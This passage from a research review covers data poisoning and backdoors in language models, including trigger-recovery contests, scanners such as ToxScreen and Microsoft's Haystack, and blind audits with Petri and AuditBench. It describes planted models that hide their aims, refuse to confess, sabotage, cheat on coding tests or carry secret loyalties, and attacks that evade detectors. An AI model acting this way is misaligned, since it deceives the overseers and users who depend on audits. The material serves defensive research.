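Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data strengthens a poison, whereas everything above assumes that it weakens the poison or, at worst, has no effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German when a user gave a certain name. The examples were lists of numbers with no German in them. They relied on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from the outputs of another copy of itself even though those outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

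After training on these examples alone, the model never responded in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists of numbers, it responded in German to 72.0 per cent of prompts containing the name and to none of the others.

Longer training does not explain the change. The model gave no German answers when it trained on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples raised the rate to at most 4.0 per cent. The kind of clean data also mattered, as the rate was zero when general instructions replaced the clean lists. The researchers also varied the poisoned share while keeping the total at 30,000 examples. Success peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

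The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, old-fashioned bird names in the training data led models to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. In another, examples of cheating on small tasks made a model give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A third used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The table compares how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present, before and after the researchers mixed in clean data.

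| Planted behaviour | Model | Poisoned data alone (%) | With clean data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 72.0 |
| German answers | Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Nineteenth-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Misread digits | Small image classifier | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The increase in misaligned answers is the most worrying but also the smallest increase. The original model already gave such answers 4.3 per cent of the time under the same instructions. The persona rates depend on a judge model that the researchers found lenient.

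Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger. The model could therefore associate the planted trait with either. Let t be the strength of its association with the task and g its association with the trigger. Training on n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones then amounts to choosing t and g to minimise

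n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g².

The first term is small when the task and the trigger together account for the trait. The second penalises any association between the task and the trait, because the clean examples contain the task but not the trait. The number q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The last two terms keep the model close to its original state. In these terms, a is much smaller than c because the task is a more prominent feature than a single name.

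Without clean data, the cheapest solution is to associate nearly all of the trait with the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers, so the trait never appears there. Clean examples make that solution expensive and push the association onto the trigger. Solving for g gives

g = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

which is also the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), g is about 3 per cent without clean data. It rises to about 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, and remains at 3 per cent if the clean data is unrelated.

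The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, including the peak at an intermediate share of poison, but it doesn't fit all of them. It predicts that no amount of poison will work without clean data, yet about 50,000 poisoned examples were enough for Gemma 3 4B. It also leaves out the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights. When the researchers switched Gemma to a simpler optimiser, the German answers disappeared. Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a hypothesis about the mechanism.

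Their evidence comes from two small language models and one image classifier, which they trained on poison they had made for the purpose. Nearly all the language experiments used LoRA, and none involved pretraining. In the earlier studies they review, no poison needed clean data to work, though in one case clean data made the poisoned behaviour more specific to its trigger. It is therefore too early to say how often clean data strengthens a poison in practice.

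Even so, a single clear case shows that one common-sense way of checking a dataset can fail. The appliance company might buy a set of training examples, fine-tune a spare model on that set alone, and find that the model still answers in English. Training a model on a mix of those examples and the company's own customer conversations could still create a backdoor. Testing a model trained on the final mixture would avoid this mistake, although the testers would still have to try the right name.

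## Tests that try to recover a planted trigger

To measure what a defender can do, researchers plant a backdoor, hide the trigger from the tester and score whether the tester's search finds it. An unrelated string may cause the same behaviour, so they separately score how closely the tester's string resembles the planted trigger and how reliably the string causes the planted behaviour.

### Two public contests

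The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used both scores. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to respond to 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Contestants received the weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

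Both scores relied on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that rises from 0 to 1 as two texts share more short runs of words. For each target output, the similarity score was

Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y∈Y} max_{x∈X} BLEU(x, y),

where Y is the set of planted triggers and X the set of guesses. Each planted trigger thus counts according to the guess that comes closest to it. The success score was the average BLEU between the target output and what the model actually produced after a guess.

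The winning team could reliably produce the target outputs, scoring 0.987 for success, but it had learned almost nothing about which triggers the organisers had planted. Its recall of 0.167 was close to chance, because guesses can share words with a trigger by accident. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) puts this baseline at about 0.14.

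One reason is that a search for strings that produce the behaviour can find strings other than the planted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues found that, on the models from the practice round, an optimiser could easily find other strings that scored better on its objective than the real triggers. The organisers tried to correct this for the final round and partly succeeded. Contestants also knew every harmful output and a fifth of the triggers in advance, which a real defender would not. One team found that starting from a known trigger sped up the search for a different output's trigger, even when the two had nothing obvious in common.

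*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest that scored entries only on how the models behaved. It used five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a different secret trigger. The organisers had poisoned a quarter of the preference data so that adding the trigger to any request switched off the model's refusals. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible, as measured by a reward model that gave lower scores to more harmful replies.

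The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4 in total across the five models, compared with −37.7 for the planted triggers and 12.0 for no added string. On one model, two entries drew more harmful replies than the planted trigger, although the report's text mentions only one. The more harmful of the two shared no token with the trigger. The team that came second overall submitted this model's exact trigger but finished third on it, so a contest that rewards harmful replies can rank the right answer below a wrong one.

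The exact match also shows that recovery is possible with the right information. The two leading teams reasoned that poisoning would most strongly change the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) of tokens in the trigger. The winners compared the five models, which came from the same original, and cut the candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. The runner-up also filled in missing parts of English words after the organisers hinted that some triggers were readable. Rando and colleagues concede that defenders are unlikely to have several versions of one model with different backdoors.

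### ToxScreen's 800 poisoned models

Hughes and colleagues gave the tester less help in ToxScreen. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to produce roughly 800 backdoored ones, and trained a clean control for every configuration. Poisoned examples made up 10 per cent of the training mixture in most models and 1 or 5 per cent in the rest.

The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or speak badly of one famous person. Some triggers were a single word or a short phrase, and others were a group of names for a politician or a style of slang. In the attack on the famous person, any discussion of that person triggered the backdoor.

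The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison, and does not know whether the model is poisoned. In the appliance case, the tester would know to watch for German but not whether anyone had planted that behaviour.

The table shows how often the behaviour appeared with the trigger and, after the slash, without it. Each figure is for the strongest backdoor with that objective in a model of that size.

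| Objective | 1B (%) | 4B (%) | 7B (%) | 8B (%) | 12B (%) | 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Label harmful requests as safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Answer in a negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Speak badly of one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

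Most of the backdoors were highly effective, as Hughes and colleagues describe them, but some were not. The negative tone barely appeared in the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, so no search could have found much in them. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45 per cent of harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger could not raise compliance as much.

They first tried three versions of prompt optimisation, which uses the model's weights to improve a string, but these found only generic jailbreaks. The paper gives no success rates for these searches, so readers can't tell how close any of them came to the trigger, but the result is consistent with the 2023 contest.

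A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. They conclude that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works.

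### When the trigger is already on the list

Adding the planted trigger to the candidates guaranteed that the look-up would try it. The experiment therefore measured whether a trigger stands out once tried, not whether a tester would think to try it.

Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular single-token trigger less than one time in five. A tester could instead try the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million prompts at 150 per token. Phrases have far too many combinations to try, so this method would never have reached the phrase that served as the trigger in some ToxScreen models.

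The look-up also placed each candidate in the trigger's position from training, which a real tester would not know. This may matter less, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position had little effect in the models it tested.

*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) uses an anomaly in how a poisoned model's attention moves between parts of the text, both to check a list of candidate triggers and to search freely for the trigger. The true trigger ranked first among 192 candidates on every poisoned model, but a search that had to build the trigger from random tokens never succeeded. The signal hardly changed until much of the trigger was in place, so the search had no partial successes to improve on. The paper therefore recommends the method for checking suspected triggers, not for discovering unknown ones.

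That is still useful to the appliance company, which has a suspicious message. It could cut the message into short phrases, try each one in many ordinary questions and see whether one produces far more German than the rest. A company that had only bought a model from a stranger would have no such phrases to start from.

### How to tell a trigger from a jailbreak

Even the top-ranked candidate may not be the trigger. In one ToxScreen model, a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked first, but the ranking was uninformative because 97 per cent of the random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor meant to suppress refusals, the median random token worked 53 per cent of the time. In two other cases, so many tokens worked that the planted trigger ranked 23rd in one and 345th in the other.

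The most direct check is to try a recovered string on a clean model, since a string that works only in the poisoned model probably depends on the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues ran the look-up on matching clean models and found no comparable outlier.

A string that works only because of the backdoor may still not be the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the backdoors it studied. In ToxScreen, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to react to names for one US president also reacted to the names of two others, up to 97 per cent of the time. A tester who found either of those names would have detected the backdoor and learned its general subject, but would have identified the wrong president as the trigger.

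Most testers have no clean control, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference inside the poisoned model. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly input x engages the model's refusal mechanism, where θ stands for the weights. They calculate σ₁, the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x. Roughly, σ₁ is large when small changes to the input strongly alter how much B depends on the weights. They then compare its value with and without a candidate c:

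ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c) / σ₁(x without c).

They propose that a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, which lowers this ratio, while most generic jailbreaks leave it higher. They report that keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

There is little evidence for this filter so far. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its method but 0.80 in its results, and does not report how many candidates fall on either side. Its comparison also averages over triggers from different attacks, which could hide individual failures. If the filter holds up in further tests, it would meet a need, because a tester could apply it to a single suspicious model.

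Broad weakness to jailbreaks was itself a warning sign. If half of all random tokens can stop a model from refusing, something has gone wrong in its training, and a developer should not release it whatever the cause. Another sign was a score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, that differed from the clean control's by up to ten percentage points. Backdoors against refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the tone of answers raised it. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by only a few points.

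Either sign is a reason to investigate a model, but neither proves poisoning, so they are weak grounds for accusing its supplier. Careless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, and a tester without a clean control would not know what TruthfulQA score to expect.

### Triggers in memorised training data

A tester could also get candidate triggers from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners look for, from a backdoor in its weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers designed to detect such backdoors. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training examples, including poisoned ones.

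The scanner works in four steps. It first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Much of the resulting text resembles the fine-tuning data. The scanner then looks for strings that keep recurring in this text, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It splits these strings into candidate triggers and scores each candidate x with

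L(x) = (1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} [γL_attn(x, p) + δL_ent(x, p) + ζL_div(x, p)],

where P is a set of ordinary prompts and the Greek letters are fixed weights.

Each term measures something that a trigger tends to change. A poisoned model often handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so L_attn is low when the model attends little to the candidate while processing the rest. L_ent is low when the output becomes more predictable, and L_div is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates greatly changes the model's actual replies.

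In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner caught 36 of 41 that produced a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags about 21 per cent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

Recovery was also much better than in the 2023 contest. For 25 of the 41 fixed-output models, the best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly, and most of the other successful candidates contained a large part of it. Two of those others worked every time although they shared little more than one character with the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers often work. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Many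 inexact versions of the trigger work on such a model, unlike the one Souly and colleagues tested with a similar-looking phrase, so how hard a trigger is to find depends partly on how precisely the model learned it.

The main reservation is that the fixed-output models were heavily poisoned. Half of their roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas 250 documents can be enough to poison the pretraining of a much larger model. A model trained on the same string in every second example will tend to reproduce it. The scanner assumes less about the backdoor than a typical detector does, but its last step still depends on the kind of backdoor. It used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that worsened advice about warranties would need a third.

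Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the idea on a different kind of backdoor. Their trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels, which a user could express in any words. They drew 512 samples from the poisoned model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about one of the novels that would not have activated the planted behaviour. In the Microsoft experiments, by contrast, the exact trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task.

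Haselhorst and colleagues ran only the scanner's sampling step, with a single setting and short samples, so this was not a full test. Their model also differed from Microsoft's in two ways: the trigger was a topic and tone instead of a fixed string, and only about 5 per cent of the training examples contained it. Either difference could explain the poor result, because a lower share of poison gives the model less to memorise, and a trigger without fixed wording gives the scanner no repeated string to find. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that the scanner would work as well on backdoors in general as it did on the ones Microsoft planted.

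### What other detectors need to know

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that compares the suspect model with a clean copy. They make the copy by fine-tuning a public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models 518 groups of other prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs.

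Groups related to the backdoor ranked well above chance for all eight backdoored models tested. For the backdoor aimed at enthusiastic readers, ordinary prompts about the novels ranked first, so an auditor would have known where to look. When the triggers were arbitrary strings, the ranking could show that someone had tampered with the model's handling of harmful requests but could not reveal the string. The test had some of the same built-in help as ToxScreen's look-up, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

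*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning to find attacks like those in PoisonForge, where a task such as writing a poem acts as the trigger. The method first measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ on each of 141 tasks and selects the three with the largest differences. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the method then samples both models' replies on the three tasks and looks for content that recurs in the fine-tuned model's replies but never appears in the original's.

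Sun and colleagues tested this method on 216 poisoned models and reported few false alarms on clean ones. Detection depended strongly on how well the attack had worked. The method flags a model only if the same new content appears in at least 60 per cent of its replies to a task, so an attack that succeeded 40 per cent of the time would normally go undetected. Sun and colleagues call the method black-box because it doesn't read the weights, but it needs token probabilities and the original model, which many commercial services would not give a tester.

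When a model writes software, a tester can name the likely harms in advance. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a test that requires only the model's outputs. The tester chooses a known type of security flaw and supplies harmless, unfinished code where it might occur. CodeScan adds each token of a vocabulary to this code in turn, collects the model's completions and looks for code structures that recur even when names and other details vary. A language model then checks whether a recurring structure contains the flaw. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan detected poisoning with over 97 per cent accuracy. It recovers the insecure code that the attacker wanted rather than the trigger, so it can also find poisoning that has no trigger.

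*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes the method that needs the least access to data. It calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and uses it to predict one token of the trigger. The researchers fixed their rule before creating the trigger designs on which they tested it, which guards against tuning the method to known answers.

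The table compares what a tester needs for each method and what the tester gets.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Other requirements | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | Inputs and outputs | The behaviour to watch for and a list containing the trigger | The trigger |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Haystack scanner | Weights | Memorised poison and a measure for the type of behaviour | The trigger or a working variant |
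| Haselhorst and colleagues, activation matching | Internal activity | A clean public model and prompts near the trigger | Topics near the trigger |
| Sun and colleagues, Localize-and-Detect | Token probabilities | The original model and a list containing the poisoned task | The poisoned task and planted content |
| Yan and colleagues, CodeScan | Inputs and outputs | A named security flaw and suitable code prompts | The planted insecure code |
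| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights | No training data or knowledge of the backdoor | One token of the trigger |

The appliance company could use the look-up on its chatbot today, because it knows the behaviour and has a suspicious message. CodeScan would not help, and Localize-and-Detect would help only if the German replies belonged to a recognisable task, such as answering questions about returns.

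Triggers defined by meaning remain especially hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the planted action and tried to infer the circumstances that caused it from the model's internal activity. This worked with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses further training to make a poisoned model output its own trigger.

Most of these tests also involve attackers who made no attempt to evade the detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* did test its method against an attacker who knew how it worked. The method recovered a trigger token from none of the 16 models, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight that were checked. Haselhorst and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they trained a model to evade their detector, as the backdoor's success rate fell from 100 per cent to at most 48 per cent. However,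 they tried this on only one backdoor, and an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly may need no more than 48 per cent.

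## Blind audits by investigator agents

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor has to identify that behaviour knowing only that the model may have one. Most tests of trigger recovery are easier because the tester knows which behaviour to look for. If nobody had kept the German transcript, an outsider hired by the appliance company to check the chatbot for anything odd would be in the auditor's position.

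Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this design, the auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model aimed to please the reward models used in preference training, and they had also trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore gave the same game to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that interpret its internal activity. Single agents tended to fixate on their early ideas and found the aim in only 13 per cent of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Both figures may be somewhat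 too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent. Success depended on the training-data search and the interpretability tools, which a tester with only black-box access would not have.

### How Petri works

Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes *seed instructions*, which describe in ordinary language a situation to create or a behaviour to look for. For each seed, an auditor model makes a plan, then writes the target model's standing instructions and the user's messages, invents tools for the target and makes up their results. If a line of questioning is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the researcher reads the highest-scoring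 transcripts.

For the appliance chatbot, the auditor model might simulate an angry customer, a stock database and a refund tool. It probably wouldn't try German product names unless a seed mentioned them.

In a pilot of Petri with 111 seeds and 14 models, Anthropic found that some models tried to blow the whistle on a fictional employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, although nobody had planted this behaviour. Individual findings like this are easier to interpret than Petri's average scores, which depend on how many seeds happen to create an opportunity for each kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic has nevertheless used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Inspect Petri*, a later version that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute, has more than 170 built-in seeds.

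A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more plausible seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor model rewrite unrealistic messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3 per cent in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. This measure does not count models that notice the test without mentioning it. The more realistic scenarios also made opportunities to misbehave less prominent, and some targets overlooked them, so a better score may not mean that a model behaves better.

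Petri's simulated coding work is still fairly easy to tell from real work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how well its transcripts pass for real ones in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. In audits for cheating on tasks, giving the auditor model real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the average score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The target models cheated about as often as before, which suggests that the poor realism had not distorted this result much.

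### AuditBench's 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues published a much larger set of auditing games in February 2026. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, criticising AI regulation when a specific law came up, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and the other half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

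The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do considerably better. In each run, it questioned one target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten predictions. The run counted as a success if a judge model found that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. Each tool had 896 runs, sixteen on each target.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs (%) |
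|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering of the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0 |
| Simulated user messages, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 53.2 |
| Replies begun by the tester, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 51.6 |

Agents needed only ordinary chat to find behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery. The Petri summaries made some behaviours easier to identify and others harder. Agents with the summaries identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. The summaries came from Petri's default seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so the 30.9 per cent is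 a poor guide to what Petri could do with seeds written for the purpose.

The three best tools make the target produce text outside its usual role. They did not help when the agent operated them by itself, with success rates of 34.5 to 35.0 per cent. They helped when an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results. Some of the gain may come from these agents being able to read far more of the target's text, because the limit of 25,000 tokens did not count the tools' output.

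Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. With text completion and an auxiliary model, agents succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession and in 82.6 per cent on those with the stronger training. The overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of about 31 per cent on models trained from demonstrations. The difference probably arises because models trained on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour tend to reproduce similar text when they continue a document. Models trained from demonstrations have seen no description of their behaviour, so the agent must create a situation that triggers the behaviour and then recognise it.

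Training models not to confess further reduced the audits' success. The milder method fine-tuned the model on answers with the revealing parts removed. The stronger one, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. For models trained with both demonstrations and KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group most resembles a future model with a real hidden fault.

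### What ten guesses do to the score

Because the agent makes ten guesses, the score measures whether at least one of them is right. If each successful set of ten contained exactly one correct guess and the agent picked one of the ten at random, the success rate for ordinary chat would fall from 35.5 to about 3.6 per cent. *AuditBench* does not report the rate for a single guess, but it probably lies between these two figures, since an agent would presumably choose better than at random.

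Some successes may also come largely from guessing. Suppose an agent that has learned nothing about its target lists ten common chatbot faults, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of matching the planted behaviour. At least one will match in 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent, of runs. The 3 per cent figure is only illustrative, but flattery and excessive deference are obvious guesses. An agent that made ten guesses without contacting the target would have been a useful baseline.

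Comparisons between tools are safer, since every agent had ten guesses. The appliance company could check the shortlist of ten suspicions about its chatbot in an afternoon, and finding one real fault would justify the work. But it could not reasonably accuse a supplier based on the list alone, since at least nine of the ten are probably wrong. The benchmark also doesn't measure the rate of false accusations, because it includes no audits of clean models. An agent required to make ten predictions will make them even if nobody planted anything.

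### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results, a discrepancy the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap".

One reason is that agents often left a tool unused or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents also wasted effort on false leads, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. Agents with Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to check ideas from the summaries.

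Even with good evidence, the agents did not always form the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool that breaks internal activity into labelled features showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The same tool worked well on another model, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent detected this bias in eight of 16 runs with the tool, up from one, because the features led it to ask about policy. It detected the bias in 15 runs with the auxiliary model's text-completion prompts.

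As a group, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with KTO. White-box access is valuable in principle, as Casper and colleagues argue, but these agents often could not use it to reach a correct answer.

### Audits with clean models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and used two models without that training as controls. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts with the settings of a real pre-release audit, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each control.

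Petri's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The judge model had usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but they did not stand out in the overall summary among thousands of others, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher found the incriminating ones by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This is good evidence for keeping a person in the process, at least with agents of that generation. It is weaker evidence that such audits would catch a real saboteur, since the researchers had not trained these models to avoid detection.

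The audits by Lamerton and Roger of models secretly loyal to one politician, published in May 2026, were much harder. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations designed to elicit it, so there was a behaviour to detect. The researchers tried five fixed techniques, each with ten prompts and three replies per prompt, and gave the auditor one of five levels of information. The table gives the highest success rate of any technique on any model at each level, after the researchers checked every reported success by hand.

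| What the auditor knew | Models with a secret loyalty | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| When the loyalty appears, but not whom it favours | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Whom the loyalty favours, but not when it appears | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 0 of 30 |
| Both | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 0 of 30 |

The samples are small, so a result of 0 in 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 11 per cent, and 5 in 30 with anything from 7 to 34 per cent. The pattern is still convincing, because five techniques failed on every model at the first three levels, and the identity of the politician made the difference. The hand checks also mattered, because only 71 of the 106 replies that the judge model had flagged across all the audits revealed the loyalty.

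Petri did no better at the first three levels, with 20 conversations per model at each. When the auditor model was given all the information, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three main models. But 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest clean model also looked loyal, because it gave bad answers to extreme requests. Without that control, an auditor might have wrongly concluded that a model with no planted loyalty had one.

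An auditor who already suspects a particular beneficiary can help confirm the suspicion by comparing detection rates with those for other candidates. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques on one model with four other politicians in place of the right one. The detection rate was 18 per cent for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. An auditor without a suspect would have to work through every plausible beneficiary and circumstance.

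### Inspection of the training data

Lamerton and Roger also checked the training data in a way that required no such suspicion. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate training conversations from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning), without mentioning loyalty or politics. It rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of three datasets, which contained different proportions of poisoned data.

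| Poisoned share of the dataset (%) | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Prompting worked poorly on the models trained on these same datasets. Even when the auditor knew which politician was involved, no fixed technique found the loyalty in more than one reply in 30. The models still showed the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out.

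The inspection became less precise as the poison became rarer, but the counts suggest that this was because there was less poison to catch and that the inspecting model did not get worse. It raised two false alarms in each sample. A random sample of 100 would contain, on average, about 12, six and three poisoned conversations respectively, so the model caught very roughly a third to a half of the poison each time.

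If those rates held for a dataset of 100,000 conversations with 0.1 per cent poison, the inspection would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 2,000 harmless ones. A determined team could read that many, and one confirmed example would be enough to start an investigation. Pretraining data is harder to inspect this way, because a few hundred poisoned documents may be hidden among many millions.

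The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also openly alarming to read, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that some poisoned data survives inspection by a judge model. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, where clean data made a poison stronger, the poisoned examples were just lists of numbers. Inspection is a good first defence for a developer who has the data, but a clean result doesn't rule out poisoning.

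### How far planted behaviours resemble real ones

All these success rates come from models that researchers deliberately altered, usually by briefly fine-tuning them on one narrow behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, readable part of the model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually.

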